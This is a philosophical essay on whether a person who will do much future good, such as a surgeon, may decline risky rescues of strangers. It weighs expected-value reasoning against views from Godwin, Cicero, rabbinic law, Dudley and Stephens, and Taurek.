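# Should an agent who will do great good put its own survival above the lives of strangers?

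## The question, and the terms needed to state it

The ethics of self-sacrifice concerns when a person must risk her life for someone else, when she may, and when doing so would be a mistake. The usual examples, such as a passer-by outside a burning building or a soldier standing over a live grenade, leave out what the rescuer would have done with the rest of her life. A doctor or a wartime leader who dies saving one stranger can no longer help the people she would have saved later, so she may seem to have a reason for holding back that the passer-by lacks. Whether she does, and how much it can justify, depends partly on ethics and partly on decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain.

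Suppose a surgeon can expect to save 1,000 people over the rest of her career (V = 1,000). Walking beside a river, she sees a stranger drowning. Swimming out would raise his chance of living by 90 percentage points (s = 0.9) but carry a 1% chance that she drowns (r = 0.01). On average, swimming out would save 0.9 lives and lose about 10, because if she drowns, the 1,000 people she would have saved die too.

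### What her survival is worth, and to whom

V is the surgeon's *future benefit*, the number of lives we can expect her to save later if she survives, beyond those that other people would save without her. We exclude those lives because some of her future patients would be saved by others if she died. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours makes the same point in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), using the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Someone else would probably have taken her job and performed many of them, so her true effect is smaller than 100 lives saved.

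*Replaceability* here means the share of a person's future good that others would do if she died. If the surgeon by the river would save 2,000 people, and her colleagues would save 1,000 of them in her absence, her replaceability is one half and V is 1,000. The figure in the example already excludes the people her colleagues would save.

Working out that share for a real person is difficult. By 2015, 80,000 Hours put less weight on the whole idea, partly because an employer may find nobody suitable to fill a post, and partly because the next-best candidate may be much worse. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, also describes an "iteration effect", in which one replacement sets off a chain of others. If the surgeon drowns and her hospital hires a successor from another hospital, that hospital then has a vacancy. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested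 in doing good effectively, defines replaceability by how much a role's impact would change if the next most likely candidate filled it. That definition suits a choice between jobs, but death removes the surgeon from every role, including any teaching or giving she would have done outside the hospital, so the wider definition fits her better.

V measures the *instrumental value* of her life, meaning what her survival is worth to other people. Her life also has value to her, but in the example the stranger has as much to lose. Smilansky (2021), in *A Puzzle about Self-Sacrificing Altruism*, distinguishes both of these from impersonal value, the value the world gains by containing an admirable person. His puzzle mainly concerns impersonal value and only marginally concerns future good. One can hold that two people have equal worth as persons and that far more lives depend on one of them, which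 is the situation at the river.

A person who gives her own survival more weight than a stranger's because of the good she will do is *self-weighting*. On the figures above, the surgeon would count her survival as 1,001 lives and the stranger's as one. Self-weighting differs from selfishness, though it can look the same. Unlike a selfish surgeon, she would go into the water if she learned that eleven other lives depended on the stranger, because the expected gain of 10.8 lives (0.9 × 12) would exceed the expected loss of 10.01 (0.01 × 1,001).

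The *break-even risk* is the rescuer's chance of dying at which a rescue is expected to lose as many lives as it saves. For the surgeon it is about 0.09%, less than a tenth of the risk she faces.

### Declining the risk, claiming the help, causing the death

The surgeon might protect her future work in three different ways. She might decline the risk and stay on the bank. She and the stranger might both be drowning when a lifeboat arrives with room for only one, and she might claim the place. Or she might be drowning and save herself by pushing him under and holding on to him until help comes.

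If only the number of lives saved mattered, her strongest case would be for killing the stranger. Staying on the bank gives up nine-tenths of a life to protect about ten, a ratio of roughly eleven to one. If she would certainly die unless she pushed him under, drowning him gives up one life to protect 1,001. So anyone who thinks she may stay on the bank but must not drown him is relying on something other than the number of lives saved.

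The usual candidate is a *constraint*, a moral bar on harming someone even when harming them would produce more good. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, use the word for restrictions that may require a person not to maximise the good and that do not come from her special relationships to others. A constraint against killing therefore protects the stranger even though the surgeon has no special relationship to him. It may also forbid her to save her own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* gives the example of a person who can save her own life only by intentionally killing an innocent one, and says that negative duties like this do not require her to make positive sacrifices for others but can oblige her to accept a loss.

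Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* collects several answers to why killing would be harder to justify than failing to save. Warren Quinn held that people have stronger rights against interference than to aid, so pushing someone's head under water takes much more to justify than not throwing him a life preserver. Frances Kamm looked at what the victim loses. If the surgeon stays on the riverbank, the stranger loses only the life he would have had through her help, but if she pushes him under when he could have kept afloat until the boat came, he loses life he would have had without her.

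Fiona Woollard's answer bears most directly on whether one argument can justify both declining a risky rescue and killing. Woollard argues that for a person's body to belong to her, she needs protection against others harming it and some freedom from demands that she use it for their benefit. On this account, the surgeon's permission to stay on the bank and the ban on drowning the stranger both come from each person's ownership of their own body. An argument of this kind for declining the risk therefore counts against killing.

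James Rachels rejected the distinction, using the example of two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones, who has come to do the same, finds him already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought the two behaved equally badly and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Quinn replied that an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die may be equally bad even though killing needs a far stronger justification. That reply seems relevant here because Smith and Jones have no justification, whereas the surgeon has a thousand patients and the dispute is about what helping them can justify.

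Even people who accept constraints disagree about whether saving a large number of lives can justify breaking one. McNaughton and Rawling note that Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally allowed no exception to the rule against intentionally killing the innocent. Other deontologists (philosophers who hold that some acts can be wrong even when they would have the best results) allow breaking a constraint to avert a catastrophe. It is not obvious whether a thousand deaths, spread over the years a surgeon would have worked, count as such a catastrophe.

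Claiming the place in the lifeboat falls between staying ashore and killing. The surgeon does not attack the stranger, but she does more than withhold her own help, since the boat and its crew are not hers. When a rescuer can save only one of two people in equal danger, the default is to give them equal chances, and *Reciprocity, inequality and unsuccessful rescues* defends an exception. If one of the two is in danger because she went beyond her duty in trying to save the other, the person she tried to save may owe it to her to bear some risk in return, and the rescuer may then favour her. The surgeon could use that argument if she had swum out to save the stranger, but so could a retired clerk who had done the same, because the argument does not depend on the surgeon's thousand patients. If the stranger already had a lifebuoy and the surgeon tore it out of his hands, her act would, by Kamm's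 test, be much closer to killing than to claiming help.

### Required, permitted or wrong

Suppose now that the surgeon only declines the risk. Staying on the bank might be required, so that swimming out would be wrong. It might be merely permitted, so that she may go or stay. Or it might be wrong, because she has a duty to go. These verdicts need different arguments, and it is easy to mistake an argument that she may stay for an argument that she must stay.

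They follow an old division of acts into the obligatory, the permitted and the prohibited. In 1958 J. O. Urmson objected that this division had no place for saintly and heroic acts, which are good to do but not bad to leave undone, as David Heyd recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002). Philosophers call such acts *supererogatory* because they go beyond what duty requires. If swimming out is supererogatory, the surgeon deserves admiration for going but no blame for staying.

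In *Heroic Supererogation*, Archer finds that the account best suited to heroes is one on which sacrifice, or the risk of it, keeps a heroic act from being a duty. A soldier who could save his comrades from a grenade at no danger to himself would have to do so. Likewise, the surgeon would have to save the stranger if r were zero. The open question is whether a 1% chance of death is enough to release her from that duty. Archer also reports wide agreement that a supererogatory act must be morally better than the alternatives that fall short of it. If the right measure of "better" is lives saved, then swimming out to the stranger is worse than staying put, and it cannot be supererogatory however brave it is.

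A *prerogative* is a moral permission to favour one's own life or projects even when doing so is worse overall, counting everyone's interests equally. The idea in this form comes from Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), which contrasts it with consequentialism, the view that one must always do what has the best outcome overall. Scheffler lets each person multiply the weight of her own interests by some fixed factor. She may choose a worse outcome if it falls short of the best one by no more than the multiplied weight of what she would sacrifice to bring the best one about.

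An example shows how this differs from self-weighting. Suppose a retired clerk is on the bank, with no future benefit (V = 0) and the same chances as the surgeon. Counting lives alone, swimming out is better by 0.89 of a life, and his own expected loss is 0.01 of a life. A prerogative to give his own life extra weight lets him stay ashore only if the weighting factor is about 90 or higher. Scheffler left the size of the factor open, so his theory does not settle the clerk's case. The clerk can still appeal to the prerogative, but not to future benefit, because he has none.

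The surgeon's future patients support a different kind of claim from a prerogative. Scheffler sharply distinguished his prerogative from the argument, made by consequentialists such as Henry Sidgwick, that people generally do more good overall by attending to their own happiness, since they know their own needs best. That argument still counts everyone's good impartially. If it succeeds, people ought to look after themselves, but only while doing so produces the most good overall. Self-weighting rests on the same kind of argument. It can imply that the surgeon must stay on the bank, which a prerogative by itself cannot, because a prerogative always leaves her free to produce the best outcome if she wishes.

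### What "reliably good" assumes

The question concerns an agent who *will* do great good, so the surgeon is reliably good by stipulation. If she lives, she will keep operating well, and she will not drift into cosmetic work or use her skills for harm. It is also stipulated that she stays on the bank for the sake of her patients, not out of fear. These stipulations do not make the future certain. V is an average over what might happen, so a researcher with a one-in-ten chance of saving 10,000 people and a nine-in-ten chance of saving nobody also has a V of 1,000.

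Nobody on a real riverbank can rely on the stipulation that they will do great good. A real surgeon has evidence about herself, such as her record, her health and her intentions, and she is assessing it when a high estimate of the good she will do would be convenient. Smilansky mentions in a footnote the argument that people willing to die for others should stay alive because they will do more good later, but he doubts that they would do significantly more.

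Theron Pummer raises a related worry in *When can you refuse to rescue?*, published by Oxford University Press. He would permit a person to refuse a sacrifice now if she can reasonably expect to have sacrificed enough for others over her lifetime. If she is quite unsure that she will help enough later, he thinks a decent person would help now. Pummer counts what the helper gives up, whereas V counts lives, and a surgeon who enjoys her work and is well paid for it might save a thousand people while giving up little. His doubt still applies, because in both cases a promise of later help is supposed to excuse a refusal today. He also observes that most people see a difference between declining to give more to charity and telling a drowning man that one already gives enough.

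### Four positions

On the future-benefit view, the surgeon should value her survival by the lives that depend on it, and she must stay on the bank if the risk of dying is 1%. Defenders of equal weight hold that the stranger's life counts for as much as hers in a rescue, whatever she would go on to do, so her future patients don't justify leaving him. Those who regard dangerous rescue as optional say she may go or stay, because morality does not require anyone to risk death for a stranger. On the settled-readiness view, she should be the kind of person who goes in when someone is drowning, without first working out what her own life is worth.

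## The case for staying alive in order to do more good

The future-benefit view starts from a premise that most of its opponents share, that every person's life matters equally. The surgeon's thousand future patients are strangers to her, just like the man in the river. They have not fallen ill yet and she doesn't know their names, but they will die if she drowns. On average, her swim would lead to about ten deaths, nearly all of them among these patients. A defender of the view would say that anyone who wants her to go is favouring the man because he is close by and visible.

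If the stranger and the 1,000 patients didn't know which of them would be in the river and which would need an operation years later, all 1,001 would want the surgeon to stay on the bank, out of self-interest alone. Having a surgeon who would swim out raises each person's chance of survival by 0.09 percentage points, because they might be the man in the river (0.9 ÷ 1,001), but lowers it by about one percentage point, because they might be a patient whose surgeon has drowned.

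This shows that she can stay without favouring herself, because her own life adds only one to a total of 1,001, and leaving it out would not change the answer. This doesn't prove that she should leave him, because by the time she has to choose, everyone can see who is in the water.

### Godwin's burning palace

In *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), the English radical William Godwin took this kind of impartiality further than most people are willing to. He imagined a fire in the palace of Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, with time to save either Fénelon or a servant. The servant was a chambermaid in the first edition and a valet in later ones.

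Godwin gave two reasons for saving Fénelon. The first was that a man of higher faculties is capable of a more refined happiness, and so his life is worth more in itself. The second was that more people depended on him. Godwin thought Fénelon's *Telemachus*, a satire on the rule of Louis XIV, had cured thousands of readers of errors and vices, and that those readers had in turn improved others. The surgeon's case requires only the second reason.

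Godwin deliberately timed the fire for the moment when Fénelon had conceived *Telemachus*, so that the book would be lost with its author. If the palace had burned after publication, readers would have had the book anyway, and much of the second reason for saving him would have gone. In general, the argument from future benefit counts only the good that would be lost if the person died now. A surgeon who has saved a thousand people and retires tomorrow has earned a great deal of gratitude, but her V may be close to zero.

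Godwin then put himself in the valet's place and concluded that he "ought to have chosen to die". He thought it would make no difference if the valet were his brother, his father or his benefactor, and asked what magic there was in the pronoun "my" that could overturn an impartial judgment.

Self-weighting follows from the same reasoning as the valet's duty. If the valet ought to die so that Fénelon can live, it is because the outcome is better when Fénelon survives. This is just as true when Fénelon is the one choosing. So if he were standing safely on the lawn and could save the valet only by dying in his place, he ought to stay where he was. Someone could accept the valet's duty and still reject Fénelon's, perhaps because it is noble to give up one's life for a more useful person and ugly to claim such a sacrifice for oneself. But that reason would not come from comparing outcomes impartially.

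Godwin came very close to this conclusion himself. He held that we have a duty to relieve anyone in distress who asks us, except where helping one person would do a greater injury to ourselves or to society, in which case the help "becomes absolutely wrong". He also thought that doing everything in one's power for others would almost always require staying alive, since a person can usually do more good in twenty years than in one. In his view, a person should be "content to die" only in the extraordinary case where his death would do more good than his life. Together these claims imply that Fénelon should not run into the fire for the valet at a serious risk to himself. Godwin did not describe that case, but in his appendix on suicide he discussed heroes who had died for their countries, such as Leonidas, and found it difficult to decide whether a voluntary death could ever outweigh twenty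 more years of usefulness.

Godwin also accepted that the view places demands on the person it protects. He wrote that a man holds his own person "as a trust in behalf of mankind" and should normally keep his body and mind in the best condition for service. On this view, a surgeon who refuses to risk her life for a drowning man because her patients need her has even less excuse for risking it by climbing a mountain for fun.

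One of Godwin's remarks about gifts of money is in tension with counting future patients. He said that a rich man must help the needy people he can find, while those he cannot find "belong to other rich men to assist". The surgeon cannot find her future patients today either. But V includes only people whom nobody else would save, so they do not belong to another surgeon. Godwin also counted the thousands of people who had yet to read *Telemachus*.

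### Cicero's exception and Hecato's plank

A similar argument appears in Cicero's *De Officiis*, a treatise on duty that he wrote in 44 BC, when his own life was in danger from Mark Antony. Cicero asks whether a wise man who is starving may take bread from someone who is of no use to anybody. He answers that taking it merely for his own benefit would be inhuman and against the law of nature, however worthless the other man is. But if the wise man takes it because he could do great service to the state and to human society by staying alive, Cicero says, he does nothing blameworthy.

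Cicero then moves from treating such an act as merely blameless to claiming that natural law supports it. He says the law of nature would transfer the necessities of life from an idle and worthless person to one who is wise, good and brave, because the good man's death would be a heavy loss to everyone. He warns that the good man must not let self-esteem and self-love turn this into a pretext for doing wrong, but he doesn't explain how a person could tell whether this had happened to him.

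Cicero's exception permits more than the surgeon needs, because it lets the useful person take something from someone else, whereas she only withholds her help. It is also too narrow for her case, because the person who loses out in his stronger statement is idle and worthless, and she knows nothing like that about the man in the river.

Later in the same book, Cicero reports some shipwreck cases from Hecato of Rhodes, a Stoic philosopher whose own works are lost. In one, a foolish man has seized a plank from a sinking ship. Hecato says a wise man who could wrest it from him must not, because that would be unjust. The ship's owner may not take the plank either, since the ship belongs to the passengers until it arrives. If two wise men have only one small plank between them, Hecato says it should go to the one whose life matters more, either for his own sake or for his country's. If their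 lives matter equally, they should settle it as if by drawing lots.

In the case of the two wise men, the less useful man has the valet's duty to give up the plank, and the more useful man has a corresponding duty to accept it. Both act on the same comparison, and neither is being selfish or heroic. Hecato's comparison counts what each man's life is worth to himself as well as its future benefit.

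Veillard (2020), in *Hecato of Rhodes and Stoic Casuistry*, points out that the case is odd because the Stoics thought virtue has no degrees. Two wise men should therefore be equally virtuous and in principle equally useful, so comparing their merits should not settle who gets the plank. She suggests that Hecato may have let the decision depend on which of them wanted to live more. If she is right, the case supports the future-benefit view less than it first seems to, because a man could get the plank for his stronger desire to live even if his survival saved no one else.

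Cicero's ruling on the bread is hard to reconcile with Hecato's on the plank. In both cases a useful person wants to take something from a useless one to survive, yet Cicero allows it and Hecato forbids it. The best explanation may be that taking the plank drowns its owner, whereas someone who loses his bread can look for more. A constraint on harming would then explain why the wise man must leave the fool his plank, however much good he would have done on shore. Veillard reports that the sceptic Carneades used a similar shipwreck to argue that a man who drowns because he spares someone weaker is just but foolish.

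### The break-even risk

Neither Godwin nor Cicero says how much danger a useful person should accept. Counting lives gives an answer. If the surgeon swims out, the stranger's chance of living rises by s, so on average she saves s lives. She also dies with probability r, and her death costs her own life and the V lives she would have saved, or 1 + V in all. Going saves more lives than it costs when

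s > r × (1 + V), which is the same as r < s ÷ (1 + V).

For the surgeon, this gives a break-even risk of 0.9 ÷ 1,001, which is about 0.09%, or roughly one chance in 1,100. At a risk of 1%, she should stay on the bank.

The same formula shows how wrong she could be about herself before the answer changed. At a 1% risk, going is better only if V is below 89. She could have overestimated the good she will do by a factor of eleven and it would still be better to stay. (The sum treats the swim as a single risk.)

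People who will do little good in the future get no such protection under the future-benefit view. For the retired clerk, whose V is zero, the break-even risk is 90%, so he would have to go in even if he had an 89% chance of drowning, while the surgeon may refuse a 1% risk. Anyone who finds the surgeon's exemption sensible and the clerk's duty outrageous probably believes that people may refuse to risk their lives for some reason other than the good they will do later.

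The sum also leaves out anyone the stranger would go on to save. If his own future benefit is U, his survival is worth 1 + U lives, and the surgeon should go when r is below s × (1 + U) ÷ (1 + V). Two surgeons with equal future benefit are in the same position as Hecato's two wise men, and each should accept up to a 90% risk to save the other. The surgeon on the bank usually won't know who is in the water. If the average stranger would save one other person, her break-even risk doubles to about 0.18%, which is still far below 1%.

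Even if she may stay out of the river, she must still try to save him in safer ways. If she can throw a rope that has a 30% chance of saving him and puts her in no danger, she must throw it, because doing so saves 0.3 lives in expectation. If she could make the swim safe enough, say by tying the rope around her waist, she would have to swim.

### Zell Kravinsky's kidney

In July 2003 Zell Kravinsky, a real-estate investor near Philadelphia who had already given away almost all of a $45 million fortune, gave one of his kidneys to a stranger. He explained his reasoning in *The Gift*, a *New Yorker* profile (Parker, 2004). He had a one-in-4,000 chance of dying in the operation, and his recipient would certainly die without it. If he let that risk stop him, he said, he would be "valuing my life at four thousand times hers".

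This is the break-even sum with s = 1, r = 1/4,000 and V = 0, and on those figures he was plainly right to donate. The result changes for a donor who will save a great many people. If she died, 1 + V lives would be lost, so a one-in-4,000 chance of death means an expected loss of more than one life once V is above 3,999. Such a donor could refuse on Kravinsky's own premises, because she would be valuing her survival at more than 4,000 lives on the grounds that that many depended on it.

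Kravinsky did consider the chance that one of his children would need a kidney that only he could supply. He estimated it at no more than one in 250,000 and decided to accept it. But he did not count the good he himself might do if he lived.

Kravinsky's friends pressed him on this point, though about money and clothes. One suggested that he donate only a third of the money and keep investing the rest, so that he could give more in the end. Kravinsky had also claimed that he ought to give his coat to a shivering stranger even if he needed it to visit an investment banker. Another friend, Barry Katz, asked what he should do if the meeting would make enough money to pay for research into AIDS prevention. Kravinsky joked that he should go to the banker's office naked. More seriously, he wanted to give the fortune away quickly because he feared losing either the money or the impulse to give.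 That fear is a reason to think that V is smaller than it looks, but it does not show that a donor who really would save 4,000 people should ignore them. It is hard to say whether Kravinsky was such a donor. By 2004 he was back in real estate, planning to give his half of a new partnership's shares to charity.

The operation has since become safer. *Thirty-Year Trends in Perioperative Mortality Risk for Living Kidney Donors* (Massie, 2024) cites an earlier estimate of 3.1 deaths within 90 days per 10,000 donations, slightly worse than Kravinsky's figure. HealthDay's *Perioperative Mortality Low for Living Kidney Donors* (2024) reports that Massie's own study of a national registry found about 3 deaths per 10,000 in the two decades to 2012 and 0.9 from 2013 to 2022. At that rate a donor who expects to save one whole life should refuse only if V is above about 11,100.

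That threshold is imprecise because the recent rate is based on only five deaths, according to NBC News' *Donating a kidney is safer than ever, reassuring research finds*. Two more deaths would have lowered the threshold to about 7,900, and two fewer would have raised it to about 18,500. The threshold also leaves out any harm that appears after 90 days. *Evaluating Risk in Kidney Living Donors* describes a Norwegian study in which donors' long-term risk of death was 1.3 times that of a comparison group, and an American study that found no increase. It notes methodological problems with both.

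Kravinsky's other premise, that his recipient would certainly die without his kidney, was too strong. The recipient, Donnell Reid, had already lived on dialysis for eight years. In *Survival Advantage Comparing Older Living Donor Versus Standard Criteria Donor Kidney Transplants*, 30.0% of waiting-list patients who received no transplant died during the study, compared with 16.5% of those who received a kidney from an older living donor. These raw figures don't account for other differences there may have been between the groups, but they suggest that refusing to donate does not make a patient's death certain.

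A kidney also extends the recipient's life, but many recipients still die early. Berger (2011) put the average gain at ten years in *Why Selling Kidneys Should Be Legal*. Suppose the donor has forty years left to live, and so does everyone she would later save. The kidney is then worth a quarter of a life, and the threshold for V above which she should refuse to donate falls to about a quarter of what it was.

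| Donor's risk of death | Refuse if V is above (kidney saves a whole life) | Refuse if V is above (kidney adds 10 years out of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,000 (Kravinsky's figure) | 3,999 | 999 |
| 0.9 in 10,000 (2013–2022) | about 11,100 | about 2,800 |

With Kravinsky's risk and the more realistic benefit, the surgeon, who has a V of 1,000, would be narrowly justified in not donating. With the newer risk, she should donate, because the expected loss would be 3.6 years of life, nearly all of them her patients', and the recipient would gain ten.

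But the work the surgeon would miss may matter more than her risk of death. Berger expected to spend three days in hospital and return to work within a month. If the surgeon's 1,000 lives are spread evenly over twenty-five years, she saves more than three people a month. Unless colleagues can cover for her or her patients can safely wait, a month's absence would lead to far more expected deaths than the small chance that she dies. She would also save fewer people if she survived a river rescue with a ruined hand. The break-even formula counts only her death, so it will often understate how much good is lost when someone whose value lies in her work attempts a rescue.

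### How many strangers she may leave to die

A 1% risk of death to save one stranger is an easy case for the future-benefit view, because many people already doubt that anyone has to take that risk. The view's verdicts become harder to accept as the number of strangers grows. If eleven people were in the water and the surgeon could give each the same 90% chance of survival, going in would save 9.9 expected lives but lose 10.01. The view therefore implies that she should let all eleven drown, even though she would have a 99% chance of surviving the rescue.

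If saving a group would certainly kill the surgeon, she should let up to 1,000 people die. At 1,001 the two outcomes are equally good, and she should give her life only if the group numbers 1,002 or more. Other people should weigh her survival the same way. A lifeboat captain who could reach either her or a ferry with 1,000 passengers, none of whom would go on to save anyone, should go to her. And if 1,000 retired clerks could keep her alive only by dying themselves, each of them should do so, like Godwin's valet.

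A defender can reply that letting 1,000 people die to save 1,001 is not strange. If two ferries were sinking and a rescuer could reach only one, we would expect him to go to the fuller one, even if it carried only one more passenger. On this view, the surgeon's case seems worse only because one group is in front of her and the other is spread over the next twenty-five years.

The comparison with the ferries works best when the future lives are nearly certain. The researcher with a one-in-ten chance of saving 10,000 people has the same V as the surgeon, so she too should let 1,000 strangers die rather than give up her own life. But there is a 90% chance that her research will fail, in which case 1,000 people will have died to save only her.

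## The case for counting every life equally

Defenders of equal weight agree with Godwin that everyone's life matters equally, but they think a person's claim to rescue comes from what that person stands to lose. The man in the river stands to lose his life, and so would the surgeon or the retired clerk if they were in the water with him. A thousand patients have good reason to hope that the surgeon survives, but their hopes don't give her a stronger claim than the clerk's.

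The oldest arguments for counting every life equally concern killing one person so that another can live. They are difficult to extend to a surgeon who merely stays on the bank.

### Ambrose and the sailor's plank

Around 390, Ambrose, the bishop of Milan, wrote a Christian counterpart to Cicero's treatise on duty. He took up Hecato's question, which Cicero had reported, of whether a wise man in a shipwreck may take a plank from an ignorant sailor. Ambrose conceded that it seems better for the common good if the wise man survives rather than the fool, but he denied that a just man and a Christian ought to save his own life by the death of another.

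One of his reasons was that a Christian may not even return the blows of an armed robber, since Christ told a follower to put away his sword. This reason also rules out self-defence, so anyone who thinks a person may fight off a murderer needs a different reason not to take the sailor's plank.

Ambrose had given a better one a little earlier, when he compared life to a race in which the runners may go as fast as they can but may not trip each other. By that standard, the surgeon could swim as hard as she liked for the last place in the lifeboat, but she couldn't hold the stranger back by the ankle. (Ambrose might not have let her race at all, because he also thought that a Christian should put others first and claim nothing for himself.)

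Ambrose's concession about the common good creates a problem for him, because he also held that the law of nature binds us to act for the good of all, and the wise man's survival seems to serve that good. He answered that injuring another person violates nature and wounds the conscience, and that such a wound is worse than death. This explains why the wise man would gain nothing by taking the plank, but not what to say to the people he would have helped on shore, who have injured nobody.

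### One jug of water

Rabbinic law distinguishes more carefully between keeping what one has and killing to survive. In a case from the Talmud, translated by Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, two people are walking through a desolate place and one has a jug of water. If they share it, both will die, but if only one drinks, he will reach a settlement. Ben Petora taught that both should drink and die, so that neither would see the other's death. Rabbi Akiva, whose ruling prevailed, cited the verse "your brother shall live with you" and held that a person's own life comes first.

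Akiva's rule gives priority to whoever holds the jug, so it is not self-weighting. Suppose the clerk has the water and the surgeon has none. On the future-benefit view, he should hand it over because the choice is between one life and 1,001, but Akiva lets him drink it. Rabbi Michael Abraham says that most authorities go further and forbid the clerk to give the water away, though he notes that Abraham Isaac Kook, a chief rabbi of Palestine under British rule, was unsure.

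A different rule applies to killing. A man asked the Babylonian sage Rava what to do if someone threatened to kill him unless he killed a third person. Rava told him to die rather than kill, and asked what made him think his blood was redder than the other man's. Aish, a Jewish educational website, explains that even a great leader must refuse to kill a lowly person in this situation.

The medieval commentators known as the Tosafists also applied Rava's question in reverse. Suppose a killer threatens to kill you unless you let him throw you onto an infant, who will be crushed. The Tosafists held that you need not die to prevent this, because you would be performing no act, and you could ask what makes the infant's blood redder than yours. Rava's question therefore rules out ranking either life above the other, and the verdict depends on whether the person under threat would be doing the killing.

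The rabbis upheld this ban even when it meant more deaths. The Tosefta, an early collection of rabbinic law, describes attackers who tell a group of Jews to hand over one of their number for execution or all be killed. It rules that they must all die rather than surrender anyone, even though surrendering one person would save the rest and he would die either way. The Tosefta makes an exception if the attackers name the person they want. Two later rabbis disagreed about when this exception applies. Rabbi Yohanan thought that naming him was enough, while Rabbi Shimon ben Lakish required that he also deserve death. Maimonides, who codified Jewish law in the twelfth century, sided with the stricter view.

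A person's usefulness counts for more in cases where nobody has to kill. The Mishnah, the earliest code of rabbinic law, sets out an order of priority for rescue. In discussing it, the Talmud places a sage ahead of a king, on the grounds that a sage who dies cannot be replaced, while any Israelite is fit to be king. *Sefer Hasidim*, a medieval German work of ethics, goes further and says that if enemies want to kill either a scholar or a layman, the layman should offer himself. It cites a man who asked to die in place of Rabbi Akiva because many people needed Akiva. The layman's duty is close to the one Godwin gave the valet.

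That passage is hard to reconcile with the usual Jewish position. According to *Self-Sacrifice to Save the Life of Another in Jewish and Christian Traditions* (2009), Jewish tradition prohibits dying to save a single individual, because God owns the body and nobody may exchange one life for another. Both traditions refuse to rank lives, but Christian ethics permits this sacrifice, following Christ's example.

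A person's usefulness can also be a reason against self-sacrifice. In *Roi Klein*, Abraham (2008) discusses an Israeli officer who threw himself on a grenade to save his soldiers. Some authorities permit such an act when it saves a whole group, but Abraham doubted that Klein's case qualified. He also argued that the commander mattered more to the mission than the soldiers did, so Klein had a reason to stay alive for the mission's sake. Even so, Abraham found it hard to regard Klein as a wrongdoer.

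Kook offered a way to reconcile these rulings. He thought our preference for saving many people over one rests on a common-sense estimate of what their lives are worth, and that this estimate could be mistaken, because one particular person might be worth as much as the many. Jewish courts may not put anyone to death on the basis of an estimate, so nobody else may kill on that basis either. But when we only have to choose whom to rescue, Kook allowed us to rely on the estimate.

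On Kook's account, the surgeon's future benefit might help decide whom a lifeboat picks up, but it could never justify drowning the stranger. Stipulating that V is 1,000 doesn't undermine his argument against killing, because V is the number of people she will save, and Kook doubted that we know the worth of the person she would kill.

### The *Mignonette*

In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), English judges had to decide whether necessity could excuse killing one person to save others. The yacht *Mignonette* had sunk in the South Atlantic, leaving Tom Dudley, Edwin Stephens, Edmund Brooks and a teenage cabin boy, Richard Parker, in an open boat with very little food and no fresh water. On the twentieth day Dudley, with Stephens's agreement, killed Parker, who was very weak. The three men ate his body, and a passing ship rescued them four days later. Brooks had not agreed to the killing,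 and only Dudley and Stephens stood trial for murder.

The jury's findings made the case for killing Parker about as strong as it could be. It found that the men would probably have starved before the ship came if they had not eaten him, and that he would probably have died before them. So killing him saved three lives and ended one that was nearly over. Dudley and Stephens had also appealed to the instrumental value of their own lives by talking about their families.

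Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, held that necessity is no defence to murder. "By what measure is the comparative value of lives to be measured?" he asked, and wondered whether it should be strength or intellect. The court sentenced both men to death, but the Crown commuted the sentences to six months in prison.

If Coleridge meant only that nobody can measure the value of a life, the surgeon has an answer, at least about her value to others, because we have stipulated V. But Coleridge knew from the jury that three men had probably survived because one had died, and the court still found the killers guilty. It seems better to read him as saying that no measure, however accurate, could justify the killing. His judgment doesn't imply that a rescuer must ignore usefulness. He did say that a captain has a duty to his crew, and the crew to their passengers, which suggests that the people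 who know most about surviving at sea may have to save themselves last.

### Whether the numbers count at all

John Taurek doubted that a group's larger size gives us any reason to save it over a smaller one. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), he imagined having a supply of a life-saving drug. One man needs all of it to survive, while five others need only a fifth each. Taurek said he would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance. He reasoned that each of the five would lose one life, just as the one man would, and that no one would suffer the loss of all five.

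If Taurek is right, the future-benefit view fails at its first step, because the surgeon's patients cannot outweigh the man in the river, whether there are a thousand of them or a million.

Pummer (2022), in *Saving the Many or the Few*, discusses another of Taurek's arguments, that if it isn't wrong to save a friend rather than three strangers, it isn't wrong to save one stranger rather than three others. Pummer replies that a friend has a special connection to the rescuer, which the lone stranger may lack. He imagines a rescuer who can send a team either to three people drowning a mile to the west or to one person drowning a mile to the east, and who knows nothing else about them. The rescuer seems to have no basis for favouring the one.

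The surgeon has some connection to the man in the river, since she can see him. Pummer asks whether we must save a nearby stranger who is looking into our eyes rather than three anonymous people far away, but he leaves the question open. If seeing someone can create a special duty, the surgeon has a reason to go to the man even if the number of lives saved matters. She would have the same reason if he were a famous researcher or a thief.

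Elizabeth Anscombe asked who is wronged when a rescuer saves one person instead of three. Pummer answers that each of the three could complain, even though none of them had a better claim than the one. She could ask why the rescuer let three people die to save that person but would not let one die to save her. A patient who dies because her surgeon drowned could make a similar complaint, in her case about a thousand deaths rather than three.

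Few defenders of equal weight will go as far as Taurek, who would have a lifeboat captain toss a coin between a ferry with 1,000 passengers and a dinghy with one. Most people want the captain to go to the ferry. Defenders who agree with them, but want the captain to ignore what the passengers would do later, must explain why he should count the people in the water but not the patients a rescued surgeon would save.

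This may be because the patients don't have enough at stake. Pummer describes a "limited addition" view, on which we add people's claims together only if each person has something similar enough to lose. Otherwise we help those who stand to lose most, however few they are. For instance, we should rescue one man from an hour of agony rather than give billions of people a laugh. The surgeon's swim would raise the stranger's chance of living by 90 percentage points and lower each patient's by one. If one point is too small a loss to count against a gain of 90, she should go in, however many patients she has.

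But small risks to many people can lead to many deaths. If a hundred surgeons each swim out to a drowning stranger, they will save about ninety of the strangers. On average one surgeon will drown, and a thousand patients she would have saved will die. Each of those patients will lose as much as any of the strangers would have.

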